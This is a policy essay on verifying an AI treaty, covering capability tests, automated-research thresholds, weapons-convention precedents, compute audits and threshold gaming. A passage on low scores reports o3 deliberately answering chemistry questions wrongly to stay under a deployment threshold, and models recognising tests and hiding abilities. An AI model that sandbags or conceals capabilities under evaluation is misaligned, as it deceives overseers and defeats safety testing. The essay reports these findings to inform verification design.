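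If a model breaks into a hardened server during a test, it can break into that kind of server. If it fails, the evaluators know only that they didn't get it to succeed. With S(h) as the model's score under a particular combination h of harness, instructions and effort, its capability is

C = max S(h)

over every combination that anyone might use. Evaluators can try only some of them, and each result gives a lower bound on C. A score above the legal limit therefore shows a violation, provided that the model didn't cheat, remember the answers or get lucky. A score below the limit doesn't show compliance.

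OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows that a low score can understate a model's ability. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with a harness that discarded its reasoning after every move and its oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the same model scored 38.3%. Under a treaty limit of 30%, a state could have gone from apparent compliance to violation because someone had found better settings.

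Safety training can also hide a capability. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sells to the general public, has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but stricter safeguards, so tests of the public product would understate what the weights can do. For several of its biological tests, Anthropic used an earlier version without the safeguards because refusals lowered the scores, but even that version occasionally refused.

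A model may also perform badly on purpose. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, describes a test of OpenAI's o3. The model came across a document indicating that developers wouldn't deploy models that scored above 50% on chemistry questions. In its written reasoning, it then planned to stay below 50%, and it deliberately gave wrong answers. A treaty could set a legal limit on the same kind of score.

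*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. METR also saw Sol reasoning about its test environment. Such awareness threatens the second and sixth tests, since evaluators may miss a capability that the model has learned to conceal.

A treaty could therefore penalise a state automatically after evaluators had demonstrated a forbidden capability, but it couldn't automatically clear a state whose model had failed to show one, or end a penalty because of a low score. CITES lifted a trade suspension on the day the missing reports arrived, but a state that claimed to have removed a capability by retraining its model would have no comparable proof.

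### Agreeing on a test in advance

Negotiators could answer much of this criticism with a counting rule. The treaty might ban any model that scores above 50% on a named test, and specify the test's harness, computing budget, number of attempts and treatment of cheating. The parties wouldn't have to agree on the model's true capability, just as the parties to START I didn't need to know how many warheads a missile actually carried. ARC Prize already uses one harness to compare models from different companies, so a common procedure is feasible.

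This is a good reply to the claim that capability can never be a trigger. A fixed procedure could pass the first and fourth tests, but the parties would have to specify even the software. Anthropic recently updated its version of a virology test that uses questions with images. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version and 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, but with a legal limit of 0.57, the update would have changed which of the two models was illegal.

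The test would need enough problems that luck has little effect on the result. A model that solves 40% of such problems on average has about a 13% chance of solving more than ten out of 20, but less than a 1% chance of solving more than 100 out of 200. Retesting would also have to be limited, because a government that could test this model five times, with 20 new problems each time, would have about a 49% chance of getting at least one score above 50%.

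Evaluators would have to keep the questions secret. Otherwise a developer could train the model to fail them while keeping the underlying ability, then restore its performance after the test. But a state facing sanctions would want to see the questions its model had answered. The parties could each contribute questions to a sealed pool, draw some at random for each test, and disclose those to the accused state afterwards. They would have to keep replacing the disclosed questions, and questions about weapons might be too dangerous to disclose at all.

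Secrecy is also difficult during the test. The developer can record the questions if the model runs on its own computers, and has to hand over the weights if the model runs on the inspectorate's. To avoid both problems, the two governments would need a data centre that both trusted, as they would for repeating parts of a training run.

An AI treaty could guard against deliberately low scores by assigning a minimum capability score to every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, much as START I set minimum warhead counts for many new missiles. But the capability test would then add little, because training compute would determine the outcome in many cases.

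A fixed test also goes out of date. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported that the model scored at or near the maximum on three benchmarks: 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. A limit of 50% on one of these tests would still be usable, because models scoring below it would still be legal. But the test couldn't distinguish a model barely good enough for a perfect score from a far more dangerous one. The parties would have to negotiate a harder test, which could be slow. The United States and the Soviet Union took sixteen years to settle how to measure compliance with their 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests.

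Testing does not help with a model that a state never submits. The treaty could require states to submit every model trained above a declared amount of compute, and a missed submission could trigger a penalty, as a missed declaration would. But a model trained in secret would go untested, so inspectors would still have to look for chips and training runs.

Even for known models, evaluators currently depend on what companies choose to share. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's private reasoning and to a version without guardrails, but had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR didn't change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, though it cautions that the evaluation wasn't formal oversight. A treaty would have to guarantee this access and end the company's right to block findings.

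### Thresholds for automated AI research

AI systems increasingly write the code and run the experiments that produce their successors, which could make AI progress much faster and reduce human oversight. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. A limit on how much AI can speed up AI research would be narrower than a ban on research towards superintelligence, but enforcing it would still require measuring the speed-up.

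The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes thresholds above which automated AI research would pose severe risks. If a company exceeded one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research or wider use of existing AI. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, gives a shorter version of the plan that sets no numbers and leaves the thresholds to guidelines from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

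The consequence is also discretionary, because a breach would trigger only "consideration" of such a move. The institute says the guidelines "needn't be followed to the letter" and values them mainly as a way to plan ahead. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025) recommends a firmer response, with companies pausing development when they observe specified warning signs unless they have protective measures in place.

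Some of the information that the Institute for Progress wants companies to publish could be turned into numerical limits. Examples are the number of human research staff, how often people review AI's work, and how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. Inspectors could check the staff numbers from payroll records. A limit based on who designed the experiments would be easy to evade, since a researcher who approved an AI system's proposal with one click could claim to have designed the experiment.

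*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the developers whose policies cover risks from autonomous AI improvement. Anthropic checks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress, and whether a model is close to replacing its researchers. It found that Mythos 5.1 met neither condition. According to FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon also lists the company's thresholds for automated AI research as not reached.

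Anthropic's number is hard to measure because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI. Suppose a company's progress becomes three times as fast while it also buys more chips. If the extra chips alone would have made progress 1.4 times as fast, AI's contribution is a factor of about 2.1, which is above the threshold. If the chips' share was 1.6 instead, AI's factor is about 1.9, which is below it.

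Even the total speed-up is uncertain. According to the Institute for Progress, Anthropic's measurements suggest that capabilities have grown faster since its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. An automatic penalty would require states to agree on one index of progress and on a formula for subtracting the effect of chips and staff, and they would have strong reasons to dispute both.

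The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a report on an internal model that "has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research, among other things. The word "demonstrated" avoids part of the problem, because capability tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. A company would have to report what it had seen, without proving that other models lacked the ability. But the company would still have to judge whether a 10% speed-up was material, and it might avoid that question by not measuring the speed-up.

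## Limits on purpose: the lesson of the biological weapons ban

Even exact measurements of what an AI system can do would not show whether a project complies with a rule about its purpose, because two projects can use the same equipment for opposite purposes. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, provides half a century of experience with such a rule.

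### What the convention bans

Article I of the convention bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. It contains no list of forbidden germs. Lawyers call this test the general-purpose criterion, because whether an agent is illegal depends on its purpose, not its identity. A second paragraph bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

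The drafters wanted the ban to cover agents that nobody had invented yet. In October 1972, six months after the signing, researchers published the first account of joining DNA from different sources. A list of known diseases would soon have been out of date, but the convention already covered any weapon made with the new technique. The criterion also allows medical work, such as growing anthrax bacteria to develop a vaccine, which a flat ban on anthrax would have stopped.

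Inspectors can't see the purpose of a piece of equipment. A company can legally use a fermenter, a heated, stirred tank for growing microbes, to make animal feed, but an army can't legally use the same tank to fill bombs, and a crew can clean it between uses. Iraq made anthrax and botulinum toxin at a plant called Al Hakam and told UN inspectors that the plant produced animal feed.

Quantities can sometimes reveal purpose. The inspectors learned that in 1988 Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the food for microbes, although its hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year. Iraq had no believable explanation, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological agents for military use. But the inspectors had needed four years, and they had powers that the Security Council imposed after the Gulf War and that no ordinary member of the convention has to accept. Iraq had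 also imported about 200 times what its hospitals needed in a year, whereas an import of 400 kg would have proved very little.

### Accusations under the convention

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then broke it with a programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The programme's main civilian cover organisation, Biopreparat, dates from the early 1970s. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Some American scientists who examined the Soviet evidence found this plausible.

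A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. When American and British experts visited four of its institutes in January 1991, they saw large fermenters and chambers for testing aerosols, but their hosts said the work was defensive. In 1992, thirteen years after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused it. The decisive evidence had come from a defector and a change of government.

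Members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add verification to the convention. The 2001 draft, about 200 pages long, would have required declarations of biodefence work, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspicious ones. The United States rejected it on 25 July that year, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence and commercial secrets. The first argument had some merit, since visitors to a laboratory can see its equipment but not what its staff intend to do with it. Supporters answered that a false declaration would at least give inspectors something to check. Inspectors in Iraq had already exposed a false account by comparing it with the country's imports of growth medium. The negotiations collapsed without American support.

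Six weeks later the New York Times revealed three secret American biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, filled with a harmless substitute. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment sold on the open market, to learn whether terrorists could do the same. It used the factory to make a harmless relative of anthrax. The third project was a plan to recreate a Russian strain of anthrax that vaccines might not protect against. The United States had left all three projects out of the yearly reports that treaty members exchange.

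The American government said all three projects were defensive, and they probably were. But some officials had worried beforehand that the bomblet was illegal, because the paragraph on weapons has no exception for defensive research. American intelligence would almost certainly have treated the same three projects in Iraq as evidence of a weapons programme. The legality of the American projects depended largely on whether other governments trusted the United States.

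In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. Nobody disputed that the laboratories existed, held dangerous pathogens and received American money. The United States said it was paying for disease surveillance and safer storage, and the UN's disarmament chief said the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. The treaty's members discussed the accusation at a formal meeting in August and September without reaching a joint conclusion.

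Russia then lodged the first complaint to the Security Council under the convention and proposed a commission of investigation. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Russia had offered little evidence, so the result was reasonable. But the same procedure would also have failed against the Soviet programme, because the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation.

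The general-purpose criterion is only partly to blame for this record. The convention has no inspectorate, and complaints go to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto. But inspectors would still have had to decide whether a fermenter was for vaccines, which the experts in 1991 couldn't settle on the spot. The criterion has worked better as a statement of what is wrong, since no government today claims a right to biological weapons.

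### Chemical weapons: the same criterion with numbers

The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines its weapons by purpose. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. But the negotiators added three lists of chemicals, called schedules, with figures that inspectors can check.

| Schedule | Example | Peaceful use | Main figures |
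|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin | Almost none beyond research and protection | A state may hold at most 1 tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | For most of the list, plants declare above 1 tonne a year and face inspection above 10 |
| 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year and face inspection above 200 |

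The one-tonne cap on Schedule 1 chemicals limits how much a state may hold, so a state with 1.2 tonnes of sarin is in violation whatever it says the sarin is for. The figures for the other schedules only determine who must file a declaration and admit inspectors. A factory can legally hold 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol if it has declared the stock, and an automatic penalty could apply to a missing declaration without anyone having to establish whether the owner planned to make ink or mustard gas.

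The purpose rule still covers chemicals that aren't on the lists. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, the attack was illegal even though an amendment didn't add that family of chemicals to Schedule 1 until more than two years later. Chlorine isn't on any schedule, because water companies use it everywhere, but using it as a weapon violates the convention.

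Negotiators of the biological weapons ban could not simply have copied the chemical schedules, because microbes multiply. With enough food and large enough tanks, a gram of bacteria that doubles every hour becomes about a tonne in twenty hours, so a limit on stocks achieves little. AI has ingredients of both kinds. Chips resemble the scheduled chemicals, since an owner can't turn one into a thousand, and a register of them stays accurate for a while. Weights and research ideas are more like microbes, because one copy is enough to make any number. The chemical model therefore suits limits on chips and training runs much better than limits on research.

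### Restricted AI research

The draft by Scher and colleagues combines a purpose rule with numbers in a similar way. Its first article bans any attempt to develop superintelligence, and later articles set the limits on compute and chips. The article on research then restricts four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI
- training methods that would work outside monitored facilities or evade the compute limits
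- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research for a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities. A Research Controls division would class restricted work as either prohibited or controlled. Governments would have to monitor controlled work and make it available for review.

The first category covers only improvements that would "significantly" raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation needed, so someone has to judge whether each project meets those thresholds. A web version of the article, *Article VIII*, avoids most of these judgments by restricting any improvement to frontier training methods that raises capabilities or efficiency, along with all research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning. This rule is easier to apply but far broader, and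 could cover a project that cut an existing chatbot's electricity bill by 2%.

Elsewhere in the draft, Scher and colleagues offer a substitute that is easier to check. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and an unlisted technique would be evidence that someone had done restricted research. This reverses the approach of the chemical schedules, which list what is dangerous and leave the rest to the purpose rule. Inspectors who already have the code for a declared run could compare it with the list without establishing why anyone had developed the technique. They would still face arguments over whether a slightly altered method counts as new, and researchers can test many ideas in far smaller runs, which the list doesn't cover.

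The division would also answer researchers' questions about where the boundary lies. A treaty could treat the division's written answers as final. If a laboratory asked about a project and was told no, any further work on it after the date of the answer would be a violation. However, this would only catch laboratories that asked, and a laboratory with something to hide would not ask.

For everything else, the draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and checks on where former AI researchers now work. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so tracking them is conceivable. But confirming that a researcher now has a job at a bank doesn't show what they work on there.

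The precedents they cite mostly depended on officials' judgment too. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, unless the government releases it. Officials therefore didn't have to classify each new idea, but they still had to decide which ideas were about nuclear weapons. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law was compatible with free speech.

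### Human involvement in military decisions

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 also concerns how people use a system rather than its size. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the account from China's state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account names no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

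The understanding was never put in writing, so there is no agreed wording to enforce. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that the governments would first have to decide which actions are "major" and how much human involvement is enough. Centrum.cz asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. An officer who approves 200 targets in an hour spends an average of 18 seconds on each, so the software may in effect be making the decisions even though a human approves every one.

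Clearer wording would help with the first of the six tests but hardly at all with the second. Drafters could require a named officer to confirm each target, and the weapon could store a signed record of the confirmation. The record would show that someone had pressed a button but not whether they had thought about the target. Neither government is likely to share these records with the other, since they would show how its forces choose targets. A state could also remove the confirmation step with a software update on the first day of a war.

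The understanding may still be useful. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A shared principle gives officers on both sides a reason to resist doing so. Xi made a similar commitment with President Biden in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but neither commitment could support an automatic penalty.

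### Sorting a company's compute by purpose

The most ambitious attempt to measure purpose in AI comes from proposals to slow the leading companies down without switching off their chips. Each company would report how much of its computing power goes to making AI more capable and how much to other things, and outside auditors would check the reports. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every way of pacing AI short of a shutdown needs this accounting, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody was watching. The auditors would have to look for hidden chips, which is the same problem as finding unregistered clusters, and also check that the visible chips did what the company claims, which requires determining the purpose of the work.

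*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that a company log every job on its chips, with the hours used, the person responsible, and the model and data involved. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into categories, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. The first two columns below come from the paper's example of a company that isn't slowing down.

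| Use of compute | Share | What an auditor would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | That the work could make AI more capable |
| Serving customers | 19% | That outsiders received the answers |
| Customer work that feeds into training | 2% | What the company did with the answers later |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | That the software only monitors |
| Other research | 4% | That any benefit to capabilities is minimal |
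| Idle | 7% | That the chips were off or unused |

They classify work with "any positive capabilities effects" as capabilities research, even if it also makes AI safer. The category includes experimenting on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running existing models to help with any of these.

The rule is deliberately lopsided because so much research serves both safety and capabilities. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them working on AI safety, published a way to train a system on people's judgments of its behaviour. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Dean and Larsen's rule counts that work as capabilities research without anyone having to establish what the researchers intended, whereas a rule based on their main intention could have counted it as safety.

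But the rule replaces arguments about intention with arguments about effect. A tool that shows why a model gives wrong answers helps safety researchers find deception and helps engineers fix mistakes. A test for dangerous skills also shows a developer where its model is weak. If any benefit counts, almost all safety research falls outside the other category and, under a cap, would compete with ordinary development for the same chips. Dean and Larsen describe the other category more loosely. They admit research with "minimal" side benefits, so auditors would have to decide what is minimal. They acknowledge that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases, but think the exact boundary matters little if companies can't gain much by exploiting it.

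The purpose of work can also change after a company reports it. Suppose a company answers a customer's question in March and trains a new model on the answer in June. The March report correctly listed the work as serving a customer, but the training in June turned it into capabilities work. Auditors would need to trace how the data is used later, or the company would have to promise not to train on it.

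Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but estimate that a proposed system of more robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors. In their example of a slowdown, capabilities research falls to 20% of a company's compute. If a treaty capped the share at 20% and the error were six percentage points, an automatic penalty could apply only to readings above 26% if it were to spare every compliant company. A company actually using 31% could then show a reading of 25% and avoid the penalty.

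That might be good enough for slowing a company down, but not for enforcing the strictest draft treaty, because 6% of a million H100-equivalents is 60,000, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours. An error rate also only makes sense if there is a correct answer. When two honest auditors disagree over whether a debugging tool is capabilities research, they can't use better logs to find out which of them is wrong.

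*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, tries to avoid classifying research by purpose. It predicts that most research will mix safety and capabilities, and that a regulator will know much less about the work than the company does. It therefore suggests, as one option, requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their compute, say 25%, to research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay the full cost of the work and give its competitors the benefits. Auditors would mainly check whether the company had published the work, which takes much less judgment than deciding whether the work was for safety.

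The group acknowledges that companies may keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it. The idea also fits badly with a treaty meant to stop progress altogether. Publication discourages a company that wants an advantage over its rivals, but it gives any new training method to every government and laboratory in the world. For that reason, Scher and colleagues' draft forbids publishing prohibited research.

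The group's simplest option, which needs the least judgment, would require a company to use all its working chips to serve outside customers. Any training run would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. Auditors would still have to confirm that the customers were real and independent, and the group warns that companies could stockpile data for later training. Another option would allow only models that finished training at least nine months ago to help with AI research. A model's age is easy to establish, but auditors would have to decide which of its tasks counted as AI research. The group thinks this is feasible with some trial and error.

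### Presuming the purpose

Scher and colleagues' draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, which nobody could safely test. It bans attempts to build such a system as well as success. Proving an attempt would normally require documents or witnesses showing what the developers wanted. The draft removes that requirement when AI development breaks the compute limits without explicit authorisation, because such development "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

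The clause is a presumption, a legal rule that treats one fact as proof of another. Suppose inspectors certify that a run used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the register contains no authorisation for it. Both facts are measurable, and the clause treats them as proof of a prohibited purpose, even if the developer says the model was for tutoring schoolchildren. The presumption lets the prohibition pass the fourth test, which it would otherwise fail.

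Criminal law uses the same device for drugs. In Singapore, a court presumes that anyone with more than two grams of pure heroin intended to traffic it, unless the accused proves otherwise. Canada once presumed this for any quantity of a narcotic. Its Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1986 because possessing a small amount doesn't make an intention to traffic likely. The accused in that case, David Oakes, had been carrying a few grams of hashish oil. The court's reasoning gives a fair way to test the AI clause, by asking how often a developer who exceeds the limit is trying to build superintelligence.

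A training run that passes the limit of 10^24 FLOP would probably very seldom be an attempt to build something that could destroy humanity. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at half its top speed, a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP costs a little over $2 million, which a national weather service could afford. The limit for further training of existing models is 10^23 FLOP. A ministry that adapted an old open model to its country's language on 64 H100s would pass that limit in less than forty days. If it had misunderstood the rules or miscounted the operations, the treaty would still presume that it had the forbidden purpose. Even a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would cost more than $100 million, might only be meant to produce a better chatbot.

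The clause makes more sense as a counting rule than as a claim about anyone's motives. The parties would agree to treat every unauthorised run above the limit as an attempt at superintelligence because they can't tell which runs are dangerous, just as START I counted an empty silo as full. Unlike the START I rule, though, applying this presumption means accusing a government of the worst act in the treaty, and the draft lets members go beyond sanctions and disrupt such projects. A rival looking for a reason to sabotage a data centre could cite the clause. The government could also be innocent because a company on its territory had hidden the run from it.

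The treaty doesn't need the presumption to halt chip sales. It can penalise the run itself, just as a speeding fine punishes the speed whether or not the driver meant to hurt someone. A presumption would matter only for harsher measures that depend on purpose, and the accused state should have a chance to rebut it. The clause itself has no provision for rebuttal, although the draft has a separate process for disputes. Members could give the state thirty days to hand over the code, data and weights to an independent panel, and suspend chip sales in the meantime. If the panel concluded that the model could only forecast weather, the state would still have exceeded the limit, but members could no longer treat it as a state trying to build superintelligence.

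The panel would have to use judgment, and a state with military secrets in its training data might prefer to stay under suspicion. The presumption also does not help with restricted research that uses few chips, so inspectors would still have to judge what that work was for.

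## Staying just below the line

Inspectors enforcing a numerical limit don't have to prove what a project is for, but a state can plan its activity around a published number. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a government wants to use 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train one model. It can comply by training a smaller model, cheat by carrying out the full run and reporting a lower total, or divide the work into four runs of 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP and declare each of them accurately.

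Lawyers call this last option structuring, which means arranging an activity so that each part stays below a threshold that the whole would cross. Better meters wouldn't expose it, because all four declarations are true. Inspectors would have to show that the runs belong together, and the treaty would need a rule for adding them up.

### Why activity gathers below a threshold

Economists call a concentration of people or firms at a threshold "bunching". *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews research on this in taxation, welfare programmes, education, regulation and pricing. The World Bank's *Ready, Set, Bunch!* gives the example of firms that report earnings just below the level where costly regulations begin.

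How strongly people bunch depends on what changes at the threshold. At a "kink", a higher tax rate applies only to income above the line. At a "notch", crossing the line raises the tax on the whole income. Suppose the rate is 10% on incomes up to 100,000 rupees and 15% on the whole of any higher income. Someone who earns 100,000 keeps 90,000, but someone who earns 101,000 keeps only 85,850. The range of incomes in which people would be better off earning less has a width of

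w = Δt × z / (1 − t − Δt)

where z is the threshold, t is the lower rate and Δt is the increase. Here that is 0.05 × 100,000 / 0.85, or about 5,900 rupees. Nobody who understood the tax would choose an income between 100,000 and 105,900.

Pakistan's income tax worked this way. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) studied every personal return filed there from 2006 to 2008 and found large clusters of self-employed people just below every notch and too few just above. But in the ranges where people would have kept more money by earning less, 50 to 80% of the self-employed and about 90% of wage earners didn't move below the notch. Experienced filers were less likely to make this mistake, and a government that employs engineers and lawyers to study a treaty limit would probably make it even less often.

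An automatic halt in chip sales also creates a notch. A state that planned a run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would be much better off stopping at 9.9 × 10^23. If it really stops there, the limit has worked. But when many runs finish close to the limit, measurement errors decide more cases. States would also learn where the penalty begins. If it starts at 1.43 × 10^24 FLOP to allow for a 30% error in estimates, they may treat that as the limit.

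A fixed penalty does less to deter large violations than small ones. In the tax example, someone who can earn 150,000 rupees accepts the higher rate and still keeps 127,500. A government that badly wants a run of 10^26 FLOP might also accept the penalty, unless it grows with the size of the run. A graduated penalty would also reduce bunching. When Pakistan let wage earners choose a schedule with kinks instead of notches in 2008, the clusters at the old notches disappeared. But inspectors would have to establish how far a run exceeded the limit, which is harder than establishing that it did.

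### The $10,000 cash report

Since 1972, American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. Drug traffickers responded by splitting their deposits, and several appeals courts held that this wasn't a crime. Congress made it one in 1986, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*.

In the best-known case, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno, Nevada, casino in October 1988 and came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. When the casino explained that it had to report cash payments above $10,000, he decided to pay with bank cheques. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee, and he went from bank to bank, buying a cheque for less than $10,000 at each.

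A jury convicted Ratzlaf of structuring, but the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction by five votes to four in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Prosecutors had proved that he meant to avoid the reports, but not that he knew splitting the payments was illegal. The same year, Congress removed the need to prove that knowledge. Under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, the offence now depends on whether someone acted "for the purpose of evading" a report, and the usual maximum sentence is five years.

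The court's majority had warned that structuring was "not inevitably nefarious". It described a shopkeeper who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week to avoid a report that might lead to a tax audit, and someone who makes small deposits for fear that a report would attract burglars. It also cited an 1862 stamp duty of two cents on cheques of $20 or more, which people could lawfully avoid by writing two cheques for $10.

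The shopkeeper was a typical target. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (TIGTA, 2017), an audit by the inspector general for the American tax service, examined 278 structuring investigations in which it could trace the money. In 91% of them the money was legal, and the owners included jewellers, restaurants and petrol stations. Agents had generally relied on the pattern of deposits and seized the money before asking for an explanation. In 54 cases the owners gave a reasonable explanation, and the auditors mostly found no sign that anyone had investigated it. The tax service had already changed its policy in 2014, and later invited about 1,800 owners to ask for their money back.

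The Treasury also has a rule that requires no proof of purpose. Since 1987, a bank that knows someone has deposited $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon has had to report them as one transaction. If the second deposit comes the next day, the rule doesn't apply, and the authorities have to rely on the offence that requires proof of purpose.

### The 10,000-ton cruiser

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, between the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, is a closer precedent because states agreed to the limits and then designed ships around them. The treaty limited battleships to a displacement of 35,000 tons, and most other warships to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns.

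Navies had weighed their ships in different ways, so the negotiators wrote a counting rule called standard displacement. It was the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. The treaty also fixed the ton at 2,240 pounds. Because fuel didn't count, navies with oceans to cross could carry more of it without giving up guns or armour. A cruiser that counted as 10,000 tons could weigh more than 13,000 with full tanks.

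Negotiators set the limit high enough for Britain to keep some recent cruisers of nearly 10,000 tons, though most cruisers had been much smaller. Within a few years all five countries were building cruisers of about that size with eight-inch guns, because a smaller ship would probably lose to a full-sized one. The people who bunch just below an income tax threshold are mainly those who would otherwise have been above it, but rivalry can also draw states up to a limit from below. A limit of 10^24 FLOP could similarly lead some governments to train larger models than they otherwise would have.

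Some navies secretly exceeded the limit. Italy's four Zara-class cruisers were each well over 1,000 tons above it, and Japan's Myōkō class was about 1,000 tons above it, though some of the Japanese excess was unplanned. The American navy was so careful that its first such cruisers were about 900 tons under the limit. In 1936 an explosion damaged one of the Italian ships, the *Gorizia*, and it went into dry dock at the British base in Gibraltar, where the British could work out that it was overweight. They apparently made no public complaint. Rivals could see the size of a ship's guns from a distance, but they needed an accident like this one to detect 1,000 extra tons.

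Japan also used a gap in the definitions. A ship counted as an aircraft carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed a smaller one, the *Ryūjō*, that would not count toward its carrier allowance. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed the gap by counting any carrier "whatever its displacement", as NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* records.

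The London treaty also capped the total tonnage of each country's heavy cruisers, which it defined by the caliber of their guns. Japan then legally built four large cruisers with 6.1-inch guns, which counted as light cruisers. After leaving the treaty system at the end of 1936, it replaced those guns with eight-inch ones, which was also legal by then.

### Chips built for an export rule

In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that had a processing performance of at least 4,800, measured in almost the same way as the TPP in Scher and colleagues' draft, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions.

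Because a chip had to meet both conditions, Nvidia only needed to change one. Within weeks it offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, followed in 2023. Nvidia did this openly and broke no rule. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. By the usual formula, that run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the limit in the strictest draft treaty.

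In October 2023 the US government dropped the condition on link speed, so that performance alone could bring a chip under the rule. It also added a measure of performance per square millimetre, to stop buyers from combining many small chips that were each below the line. It created a band between the chips that needed a licence and those that didn't, in which exporters had to notify the government before shipping. For many chips this band began at a performance of 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a performance of 2,368.

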